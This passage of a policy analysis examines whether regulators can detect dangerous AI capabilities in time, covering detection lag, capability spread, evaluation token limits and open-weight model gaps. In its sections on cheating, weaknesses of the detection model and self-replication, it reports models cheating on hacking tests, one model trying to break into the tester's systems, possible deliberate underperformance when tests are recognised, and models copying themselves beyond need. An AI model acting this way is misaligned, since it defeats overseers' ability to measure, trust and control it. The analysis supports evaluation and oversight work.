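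The detection lag varies from case to case, so a regulator meets these conditions only with some probability. Suppose one step in the Bova model takes a month, response takes two months and the follower gap is four months. This leaves two months to catch the leader, which the strong tests do 98% of the time and the weak ones 63%. With a follower gap of three months, the figures fall to 86% and 39%. With a gap of two months or less, even perfect tests would catch the leader too late, and the regulator could stop the follower only by responding faster or setting the alarm earlier.

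Some definitions of danger can themselves delay detection. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a threshold for accelerating AI progress. A company crosses it when its models improve at five times the baseline rate, measured between models released at least three months apart. The minimum interval makes the measurement steadier, but in three months at that speed, a company makes as much progress as it would in fifteen months at the baseline rate.

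Response times could be much shorter for automatic measures. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a precautionary shutdown can act on a warning signal before anyone understands the underlying problem, and that some safeguards block hazardous actions without anyone first detecting a specific danger. The two timing conditions apply only to restrictions that wait for someone to recognise the danger.

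Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, derives a similar condition for a pause agreed between two rival countries. If the country that is behind secretly resumes development, the time the leader takes to detect this plus the time it takes to restart its own programme must be shorter than the time the follower needs to catch up. The remedy differs from a regulator's because the leader protects its position by resuming development itself, and nobody stops the dangerous project.

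The risk of detection can also deter cheating. In Gan's example, a 32% chance of catching a secret advance within twelve months is enough to make cheating no better than complying. A country that cheats anyway would succeed 68% of the time. To reduce that to 5%, the two countries would need almost eight times as much monitoring, which is more than four times what either would be willing to pay. Monitoring that deters a calculating government may therefore offer little protection against a reckless one.

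### How capabilities spread

The follower gap depends on how quickly a capability spreads from the leader to everyone else. Training a model to a given standard gets cheaper as chips and methods improve, and Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) describe two effects of this in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. More developers can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and each developer can get more performance for the same money (the performance effect).

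Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual. A model gains some "Capability X" once its performance passes a fixed level. The large investor gets there first, then the company and eventually the individual. By then the large investor is well ahead and may have found other capabilities. On this account, a dangerous capability will usually appear first at one of a few well-funded developers, which are the easiest to watch. Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible actors the "critical period". Governments need that time to prepare defences or limit the spread. The period starts when someone discovers the capability, so a long detection lag shortens it.

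In the basic version of this model, every developer has the same methods and a constant budget, so two developers with equal budgets reach Capability X at the same moment and the follower gap is zero. Gaps between such developers come from complications that Pilz and colleagues add later. Leaders can widen the gap by raising their spending faster than others or keeping their methods secret. The gap closes at once if the leader publishes its model's parameters or someone steals them.

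Gan's model includes this kind of spread too. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader, and it learns less from the leader as it gets closer. A follower six months behind therefore needs about twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped. This helps a regulator who halts the leader, because the halt lengthens the follower gap. The benefit shrinks as computing power grows. After a two-year pause, the same follower would need less than six months, although the difference in capability had not changed. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need 4.4 months from the start.

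Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that small developers will eventually come close to matching the leaders. They compare a model trained on a fixed budget of $1,000 with a leading model whose training budget grows about 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit from better chips and methods. The leader's advantage grows for a little over three years, then shrinks towards zero because each increase in computing power reduces a model's prediction errors by less than the one before.

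But the delay between the leader and the small developer does not shrink. At the growth rates Gundlach and colleagues use, the leader's effective computing power grows about 14-fold a year and the small developer's about 4-fold. The small developer therefore needs almost two years to gain what the leader gains in one, and it takes nearly six years to reach the level the leader reaches in three. If danger begins at a fixed level of ability, this delay matters more to a regulator than the difference in scores.

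*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include all three from the earlier paper, shows that even the convergence in scores depends on the measure. It proves that the gap always closes on a measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly, but may never close on one without a limit, such as time horizon. A fixed task, like guiding a novice through one known recipe for a weapon, resembles a measure with a limit, and many developers' models would eventually master it. In a contest between attackers and defenders, a small lead might stay valuable for much longer.

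### How many models regulators would face

Regulators also need to know how many systems they would have to examine. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many publicly released models will exceed various compute thresholds. Kumar and Manning project how much computing power developers will use for AI, estimate the share that will go into training released models, and divide that share between large and small models according to past patterns.

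The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 77 models above that level by the end of 2026 and 165 by the end of 2028 (90% range 103 to 306). For models above 10²⁷ operations, their median forecast is 2 by the end of 2026 and 27 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, concludes from its own projection that regulators who use such thresholds will have to cope with many qualifying models or raise the threshold over time.

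A threshold that moves with the frontier captures a steadier number of models each year. Kumar and Manning expect about 15 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest training run, and about 7 within a factor of three. A well-staffed regulator could probably handle that many, but models of a given size fall below the threshold as the largest training runs grow, even if they are dangerous.

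The forecasts have several weaknesses. Kumar and Manning tested their method on the counts for 2020 to 2023, and all of them fell within its 90% ranges, but they had used data from those years to build it. Some of the underlying data are guesses, because Epoch AI finds large models from lesser-known developers partly by looking for benchmark scores as high as those of models it knows to be large. The forecasts also count released models, so they leave out internal ones and count a company several times if it releases several models. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that the existing thresholds ignore the computing power a model uses when it runs, which a developer can increase to get frontier abilities from a model below the threshold.

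The number of developers matters because testers' time is limited. Bova and colleagues treat sensitivity as roughly proportional to effort. If a team could achieve a sensitivity of 2 for one developer but had to split its effort equally among five, each would get 0.4. The miss rate for each developer would rise from almost nothing to about 14%, and if misses were independent, the chance of catching all five would be 48%. These figures are probably too pessimistic, since a team can use many of the same tests on every model.

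### Weaknesses of the detection model

A single number can't rank AI systems by danger when their abilities differ. One system might be able to help design a pathogen but be unable to run a long project by itself, while another has the opposite strengths. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the greatest risks come from combinations of abilities.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which models have six separate capabilities and the regulator sees only public information. Keeping test questions and scoring weights secret brought scores closer to users' experience on most benchmarks, but moved them further from it on a few. In the Bova model, by contrast, a more sensitive test never makes the estimate worse. The market simulation is also stylised, and it measures user satisfaction instead of danger, but it gives a reason to doubt that changes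 meant to improve tests always do so.

Leaving out false alarms makes the regulator's job look easier than it is. Suppose that fifteen new models appear near the frontier in a year, that one of them is dangerous, and that the tests wrongly flag 5% of safe models. About two in five alarms would be false. The regulator would have to check each alarm before acting, which would slow its response, and companies would have good grounds to dispute any particular alarm.

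The formula also assumes that each test has an independent chance of catching the system. That assumption fails if a system deliberately underperforms whenever it recognises a test, because all the tests would then miss its capabilities together. If there were a 10% chance of this, the miss rate could never fall below 10%, however many tests of the same kind the regulator added. The strong tests in the first example miss almost nothing only because the formula leaves out this possibility.

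Bova and colleagues say that their numbers are "purely for the purpose of illustration", and replacing them with real ones would be hard. They considered tests by METR, which reports the share of tasks that a model completes, and by Apollo Research, which reports the share of responses in which a model uses deception to pursue goals its developers did not intend. Neither figure gives the chance that the tests would have caught a more dangerous ability if the model had one, and Bova and colleagues leave estimating that chance to future work.

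## Experiments on how much of a model's ability tests reveal

Testers can detect a dangerous ability only if they manage to bring it out. A model that breaks into a practice server clearly can do so, but one that fails may lack the ability or may have been given a poor prompt, the wrong tools or too little time. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a success as setting a lower bound on what a model can do. Failures, however many, don't set an upper bound, because nobody has a principled way to tell when testers have brought out everything the model can do.

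Their example is GPT-4 Turbo's performance on CyberSecEval 2, a collection of hacking tests, where it exploited 5% of the software flaws of one common type. A later effort called Project Naptime changed only the scaffolding, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work. The same model then exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts. A regulator who relied on the original result would have underestimated the model's first-attempt success rate by a factor of fourteen.

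Watching for precursor capabilities gives warning only if the precursor appears first and testers notice it before the dangerous ability arrives. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that either is assured. A model might go from the precursor to the dangerous ability between two scheduled tests, or gain both at once, for instance if someone finds a better elicitation method that unlocks them together. The regulator would then get no warning, whatever threshold it had set.

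### What evaluators can do without an upper bound

To assess misuse, testers only need to find the abilities an attacker could find, and Barnett and Thiergart accept that this is possible in principle. Testers can use a version of the model without safety training and train it further on the dangerous task. If they still can't get useful help from it, an amateur probably can't either. They lose this advantage if someone steals or publishes the weights, and they may never match the experts a hostile state can employ. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that existing evaluations overlooked important threats or drew out too little of what models could do.

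None of this helps much with a model that acts on its own, since it might use abilities no human tester thought to look for. Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be.

AISI has been more hopeful about showing that an ability is absent. In November 2024 it published a template for arguing that a system lacks offensive cyber capabilities. Its later experiments suggest that testers making this argument should keep giving the model more computing time until its results stop improving. They also show how often testers stop too early.

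### Computing time

Most tests limit how many tokens (words and word fragments) a model may read and write. With more tokens, a model can try more approaches and correct more mistakes. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), AISI and the security company Irregular ran their private hacking tests with much higher limits than usual. Raising the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million let the models solve another 8% or so of AISI's tasks. Newer models made better use of the extra tokens.

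McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI tried the same thing in other subjects in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks. Each model attempted each task ten times and could keep submitting new answers. In half of the attempts, it was shown each answer's score. The gains from going beyond the usual limit varied widely.

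| Benchmark | Subject | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line computing | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
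| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains are uncertain because they varied widely between models and the team used only 12 FrontierMath problems. The software benchmarks may have gained little because testers already allow millions of tokens for them. For hacking, McFadyen and colleagues reused earlier AISI data on ten models, all of which were still improving on the main set of tasks at the limit of 50 million tokens. AISI had therefore not measured the full extent of the models' hacking ability, the clearest precursor capability in the study.

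AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the hacking results as time horizons. At an 80% success rate, the horizon of the newest models rises from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest ones first. One of AISI's simulated cyberattacks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens. AISI estimates that a task that takes a person a week would take a model billions of tokens.

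A regulator who tested only at the lower limit would find out late. AISI had estimated from those tests that the time horizon was doubling every 4.7 months, and going from 2 hours to 14 takes almost three doublings. At that pace, the low-limit tests would take about thirteen months to show 14 hours, more than three times the four-month lead over open models that Chan and colleagues cite. The regulator would also underestimate the speed of progress, because the trend for models from the past year is about 60% steeper at the higher limit. A warning margin that seemed to allow 16 weeks would allow only 10.

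Testing at the higher limit of 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 per run on average, and always less than $60. An attacker could afford that too, so results at this limit are a better guide to danger. However, the total cost grows with the number of tasks and repeats. On AISI's hacking tasks, each doubling of the limit adds about the same number of points to the success rate, so each further gain costs twice as much as the one before.

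AISI now tests models at several limits and looks for the point at which they stop solving harder tasks. Results that level off are better evidence of a ceiling on a model's ability than one low score, but they show only that one way of testing can't raise the score further. McFadyen and colleagues warn that other scaffolding might produce gains where theirs did not. GPT-4 Turbo might well have levelled off far below 71% on the original hacking test, however many tokens it had.

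The scoring rule in these experiments pushed results in the opposite direction. McFadyen and colleagues counted most tasks as solved if any of a model's answers was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When they counted only the first or last answer from the attempts without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. This probably matters little for hacking, since an attacker can usually see whether a break-in worked, but it matters more in biology, where checking an answer can take weeks.

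### Cheating

Too little computing time makes a model look weaker than it is, while cheating can make it look stronger. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model AISI had checked sometimes tried to cheat on its hacking tests. In these tests, a model has to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system. Under AISI's definition, a model cheats if it breaks the rules or goes outside the scope of the task to find the string, for example by searching the internet for the solution. The model doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone.

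AISI used another AI model to search the records of each run for cheating, and checked its accuracy against cases that people had identified. The news site The Decoder reports rates for five models, from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The true rates may be higher, because the monitoring model can miss cases. More capable models did not consistently cheat more often.

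If a model cheats on a test and nobody notices, the test overstates what the model can do. AISI has people review the transcripts behind every capability result it publishes, and to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated those results. The review takes time, which lengthens the detection lag. Asking the models can't reliably replace it, because they described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time.

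In one case AISI had set up a test incorrectly, so that nobody could have solved it. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service in an attempt to get into AISI's systems. This set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI thinks it could have succeeded against weaker defences. The result counted as a failed task, but a regulator worried about loss of control could learn more from it than from many of the successes.

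Even when testers catch a model's attempts to cheat, they have to decide how to score those attempts. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffolding. The estimate of the model's time horizon on software tasks, at a 50% success rate, depended on how METR scored the cheating. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gave about 11 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours (95% confidence interval: 13 to 11,400 hours). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, well beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably.

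METR normally counts cheating as failure, which can understate a model's ability, because a model that took a forbidden shortcut might also have been able to complete the task without it. If testers miss the cheating or count it as success, the result can instead overstate the model's ability.

METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded from OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. Both are weak substitutes for a test, because the scores came from the company METR was checking and the trend is least useful for spotting a model that has jumped ahead of it, which is the case a regulator most needs to catch. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

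### A randomised trial in a laboratory

A model that answers hard questions about viruses may still be little help to a beginner in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters.

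For eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions on how to reach it. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

In the group with AI, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the group without it. Neither this difference nor the difference on any single task across all participants was statistically significant. The AI group seemed to do better at growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the other group, and its successful members finished about six days sooner on average. People in the AI group also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they did not finish.

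The trial is good evidence that these models did not transform what novices could do, but poor evidence against a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that about 19% of people would succeed without AI and 40% with it. Because so few succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. Pooling the results of all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. A figure below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

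The trial also does not show what more skilled users could have got out of the same models, so it may understate the danger. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and those who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. But the trial was also easier than a real attempt, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks.

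The models were also out of date by the time the results appeared. The trial started on 26 June 2025 with models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and added newer ones, including GPT-5, in August. Hong and colleagues published the results on 18 February 2026, after Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI had released GPT-5.2.

The results were published almost eight months after the first session, about twice the four-month lead that Chan and colleagues cite. Researchers could give a regulator their results before publication, but they can't do much to speed up eight weeks of laboratory work. The strongest method of measuring how much a model helps people is therefore slow. Regulators could use such trials to learn how far to trust benchmark scores for later models, but they would struggle to get an answer about a new model in time to act on it.

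Researchers can test people on computer-based tasks instead of in a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study from February 2026, recruited 10 people from fields such as English and philosophy for written and multiple-choice questions, and 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds for longer tasks that needed programming. Such tests are easier to organise than laboratory trials, but testing the first group still took two months. They also leave out the practical work that nearly everyone in the laboratory trial failed at.

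### Opposite verdicts on self-replication

The dispute between Fudan University and Shanghai AI Laboratory over Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B shows that testers can agree on what a model did but disagree about whether it crossed a red line.

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan (2024) gave each model control of a computer that held the model's files and told it to replicate itself. They counted a trial as a success if a separate, working copy was running at the end. They considered this ability enough to cross the red line.

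*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) describes a test of whether models replicate without being asked to. Each model ran an online service on a cluster of computers, with an operating manual and an instruction to fix the service when too many requests came in. The model could do this by starting more copies of itself.

| | Fudan | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Replicate yourself | Keep the service healthy |
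| Qwen-2.5-72B copied itself | 9 of 10 trials | 10 of 10 trials |
| Llama-3.1-70B copied itself | 5 of 10 trials | 7 of 10 trials |
| Verdict | Red line crossed | Red line not crossed |

Both models copied themselves more often in Shanghai, where the verdict was milder. The Shanghai researchers reserve the red zone for risks serious enough to suspend development or deployment, and have a yellow zone for early warnings. Their safety score also treats copying as a problem mainly when a model overdoes it:

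safety score = 1 − R × (½E + ½C)

R is the share of trials in which the model copies itself, E is the share in which it makes more copies than the task needs, and C is the total number of copies, rescaled to between 0 and 1. Llama never made more copies than it needed, so its score can't fall below 0.65. Qwen made more than it needed in every trial, so its score can't exceed 0.5, but it still did not cross the red line.

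The two teams also used different definitions of a copy. Pan and colleagues used only models they could download, because a copy that depends on a company's servers stops working when the company turns them off. Shanghai AI Lab recorded Claude and GPT-4o as replicating themselves, although it accessed both through their developers' servers and could not have copied their weights.

A regulator concerned about misuse would want something like the Fudan test, since a criminal could tell the model to copy itself. A regulator concerned about loss of control would also need to know what a model does without being asked. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, an update from the Shanghai laboratory, report that some highly capable models kept their copying within limits while others of similar ability did not. Neither experiment shows that these models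 could have spread across the internet by themselves, because the models did not have to pay for computers or break into someone else's.

Fudan's results also conflicted with those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Both companies had tested their own models on parts of the replication process and reported that the models could do few of the key parts. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested the whole process and found that 11 of 32 systems could complete it. One used a model with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer. The companies' models ranked well above all of these on many public benchmarks.

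The difference could come from the tasks or from the scaffolding, which Pan and colleagues at Fudan had altered so that models planned three steps ahead and listed what they still lacked. The team published its scaffolding but says the companies had not released enough detail about theirs for others to repeat the tests easily.

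## Measurements of capability growth and of the gap between developers

Even a thorough test shows only what one model could do when it was tested. To plan ahead, regulators also need to know how fast the leading models are improving and how soon other developers catch up. Testers have measured both, most thoroughly for hacking and software work.

### How fast hacking ability is growing

AISI bases its time horizons for hacking on how long tasks take human experts. These times were measured for more than a third of the tasks, and the rest are experts' guesses. At an 80% success rate, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. Fitting an exponential curve to the horizon of the best model at each date gives the time the horizon takes to double.

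In November 2025, AISI estimated that autonomous AI cyber capability was doubling every eight months, which its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes as an upper bound. By February 2026, the estimate was 4.7 months, according to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The estimate fell because the earlier one used results going back to 2023, while the later one starts in late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, not because progress suddenly sped up that winter. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

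The doubling time determines how much warning a safety margin gives a regulator. If the regulator sets its alarm at a quarter of the task length it considers dangerous, the task length that models can handle has to double twice after the alarm to reach the dangerous level. That takes 16 months at the first estimate and a little over nine at the second.

Leaving out any one model moves the 4.7-month figure only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The estimate's main weakness is the shortage of long tasks. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, so the suite can't measure the upper limit of either model's ability. AISI got these results with its low limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

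AISI therefore also uses cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must break through step by step. A later version of Mythos Preview completed both of AISI's ranges, including one that no model had solved before. The later version had the same name as the one AISI had tested earlier, so a regulator who tested each named model once would have missed the improvement.

Harder ranges have not stayed unsolved for long either. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at it, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, tested with their cyber safeguards off, succeeded in every run they completed. An alert triggered only when a model solved the whole range would have given no warning before the first of these models. Counting the steps a model completes, as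 AISI does on its older ranges, should give more warning.

### METR's time horizon and its ceiling

METR's time horizons cover software engineering, machine learning and some cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it fits a logistic curve to each model's results. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a human t hours is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

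where h is the time horizon at a 50% success rate and b measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon at 80% is h divided by 4^(1/b), so if b is 1, it is a quarter of the horizon at 50%.

A time horizon only roughly separates the tasks a model can do from those it can't. GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from skilled contractors who are new to the task, and someone who already knew the project would usually be faster.

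METR once estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. After METR added longer tasks in January 2026, *METR Time Horizons* calculated that they were growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results since late 2024, which is close to AISI's own figure for hacking.

Even people who follow these trends closely have guessed too low. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March this forecast already looked much too conservative, as Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, compared with five for a model released two and a half months earlier. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 4.2 months,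 progress from the bottom of that range to the top would take 15 months.

The interval was so wide because METR was running out of tasks that the best models failed. In its February progress report, METR (2026) called even the enlarged set "nearly saturated". In May, its 17-hour estimate for an early version of Mythos Preview exceeded what those tasks could measure reliably. METR had not measured GPT-5.5, the other model behind April's jump in hacking ability. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound but could not find one. It judged the model roughly on trend, partly from evidence that Anthropic supplied.

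METR published results from a longer set of tasks on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities also "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, horizons would have more than tripled between the May estimate and the new results.

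### How far to trust the trend

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times are all too high or too low by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons shift by a factor of 2.3. At 3.6 months per doubling, a model would then cross a given threshold more than four months earlier or later, a difference as long as some estimates of the follower gap.

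Successive doublings of the time horizon also don't represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems from their results on 228 tasks. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A regulator who set a warning margin in doublings would get different amounts of warning at different points on the scale.

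A bigger doubt is whether the trend applies outside tasks that a computer can mark. METR's November tests included some that need judgment, and the models did worse on these, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, for example, and its staff did not find a single one useful. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, but these mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can easily check answers during training. Kelly Hong of Epoch AI tried six models on the organisation's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

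*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that the difference is growing.

This should reassure a regulator more about some dangers than others. The fast trend is probably the right guide for cyberattacks, where success is easy to check. Automated AI research needs more judgment about what to try next, so the fast trend may exaggerate how close that danger is.

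METR studied Anthropic from the inside and estimated that its models' scores on a benchmark index had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI had probably caused much of the acceleration but had no decisive evidence. If dangerous capabilities sped up by the same factor, a warning margin planned in 2025 would last about half as long as expected.

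Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Close competition therefore gives a developer a reason to withhold the figures that would show how fast it is progressing.

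### How far open-weight models trail

The best-documented gap between leading models and their followers is between closed models, which stay on their developers' servers, and open-weight ones. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated this gap at 4 to 7 months for hacking. AISI had measured 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI measures the gap by finding an earlier closed model that performs about as well as the open-weight one and counting the months between their releases.

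AISI tested two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The first part of the comparison used 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws and breaking encryption. Eighteen were for people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. The two Chinese models still matched the same closed models when AISI raised the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million and used all 96 tasks in the suite.

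The second part used ranges, mainly The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps, and each model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even when new.

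| Open-weight model | Test | Behind closed models by |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | More than 7 months |

The headline estimate of 4 to 7 months therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. AISI treats the cyber ranges as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The study covers only hacking, so the gap could be quite different in biology or AI research. AISI also made no special effort to elicit the open-weight models' best performance, so it probably understated their capabilities slightly.

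It is also unclear how much the gap has narrowed. AISI's 2025 measurements gave a gap of 6 to 10 months, but its *Frontier AI Trends Report* cited outside data that gave 4 to 8 months for general ability. The choice of measure changes the estimate by nearly as much as the gap has supposedly narrowed since then.

The open-weight models were cheaper to run. A full attempt at the range cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus, which may partly make up for V4-Pro being weaker. The models' safeguards did little to hinder the tests. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got round this by asking again.

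### Kimi K3 and the gap between the United States and China

AISI warned in July that its figures did not show whether open-weight models would match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. The first test of this was Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July. CAISI (2026) assessed it jointly with AISI and found it well behind the best American models.

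| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws turned into full control of the target, of 41 | n/a | 0 | 20 |
| Steps completed on The Last Ones, of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in turning known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed* reports the American average on it.

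Kimi K3, an open-weight model, completed The Last Ones in one of its ten attempts. AISI had reported in April that Mythos Preview was the first model to do so. The first open-weight model to complete the attack therefore came only about three months after the first closed one, although the best closed models succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten. For an attacker who can make many attempts, the first success matters more than the average success rate.

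Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a similar sequence on another set of long attacks. Every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025, closed models began to solve some of the attacks in early 2026, and Kimi K3 did so by the summer.

Moonshot followed with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. Moonshot said it had reduced the new model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). But AISI found it about as capable as Claude Mythos 5, from June, on three new ranges with better security (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). On one of them, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos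 5* (2026). Kimi refused none of the tasks. Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better, but the two were clearly close. Kimi came about four months after Mythos 5, and AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held since July.

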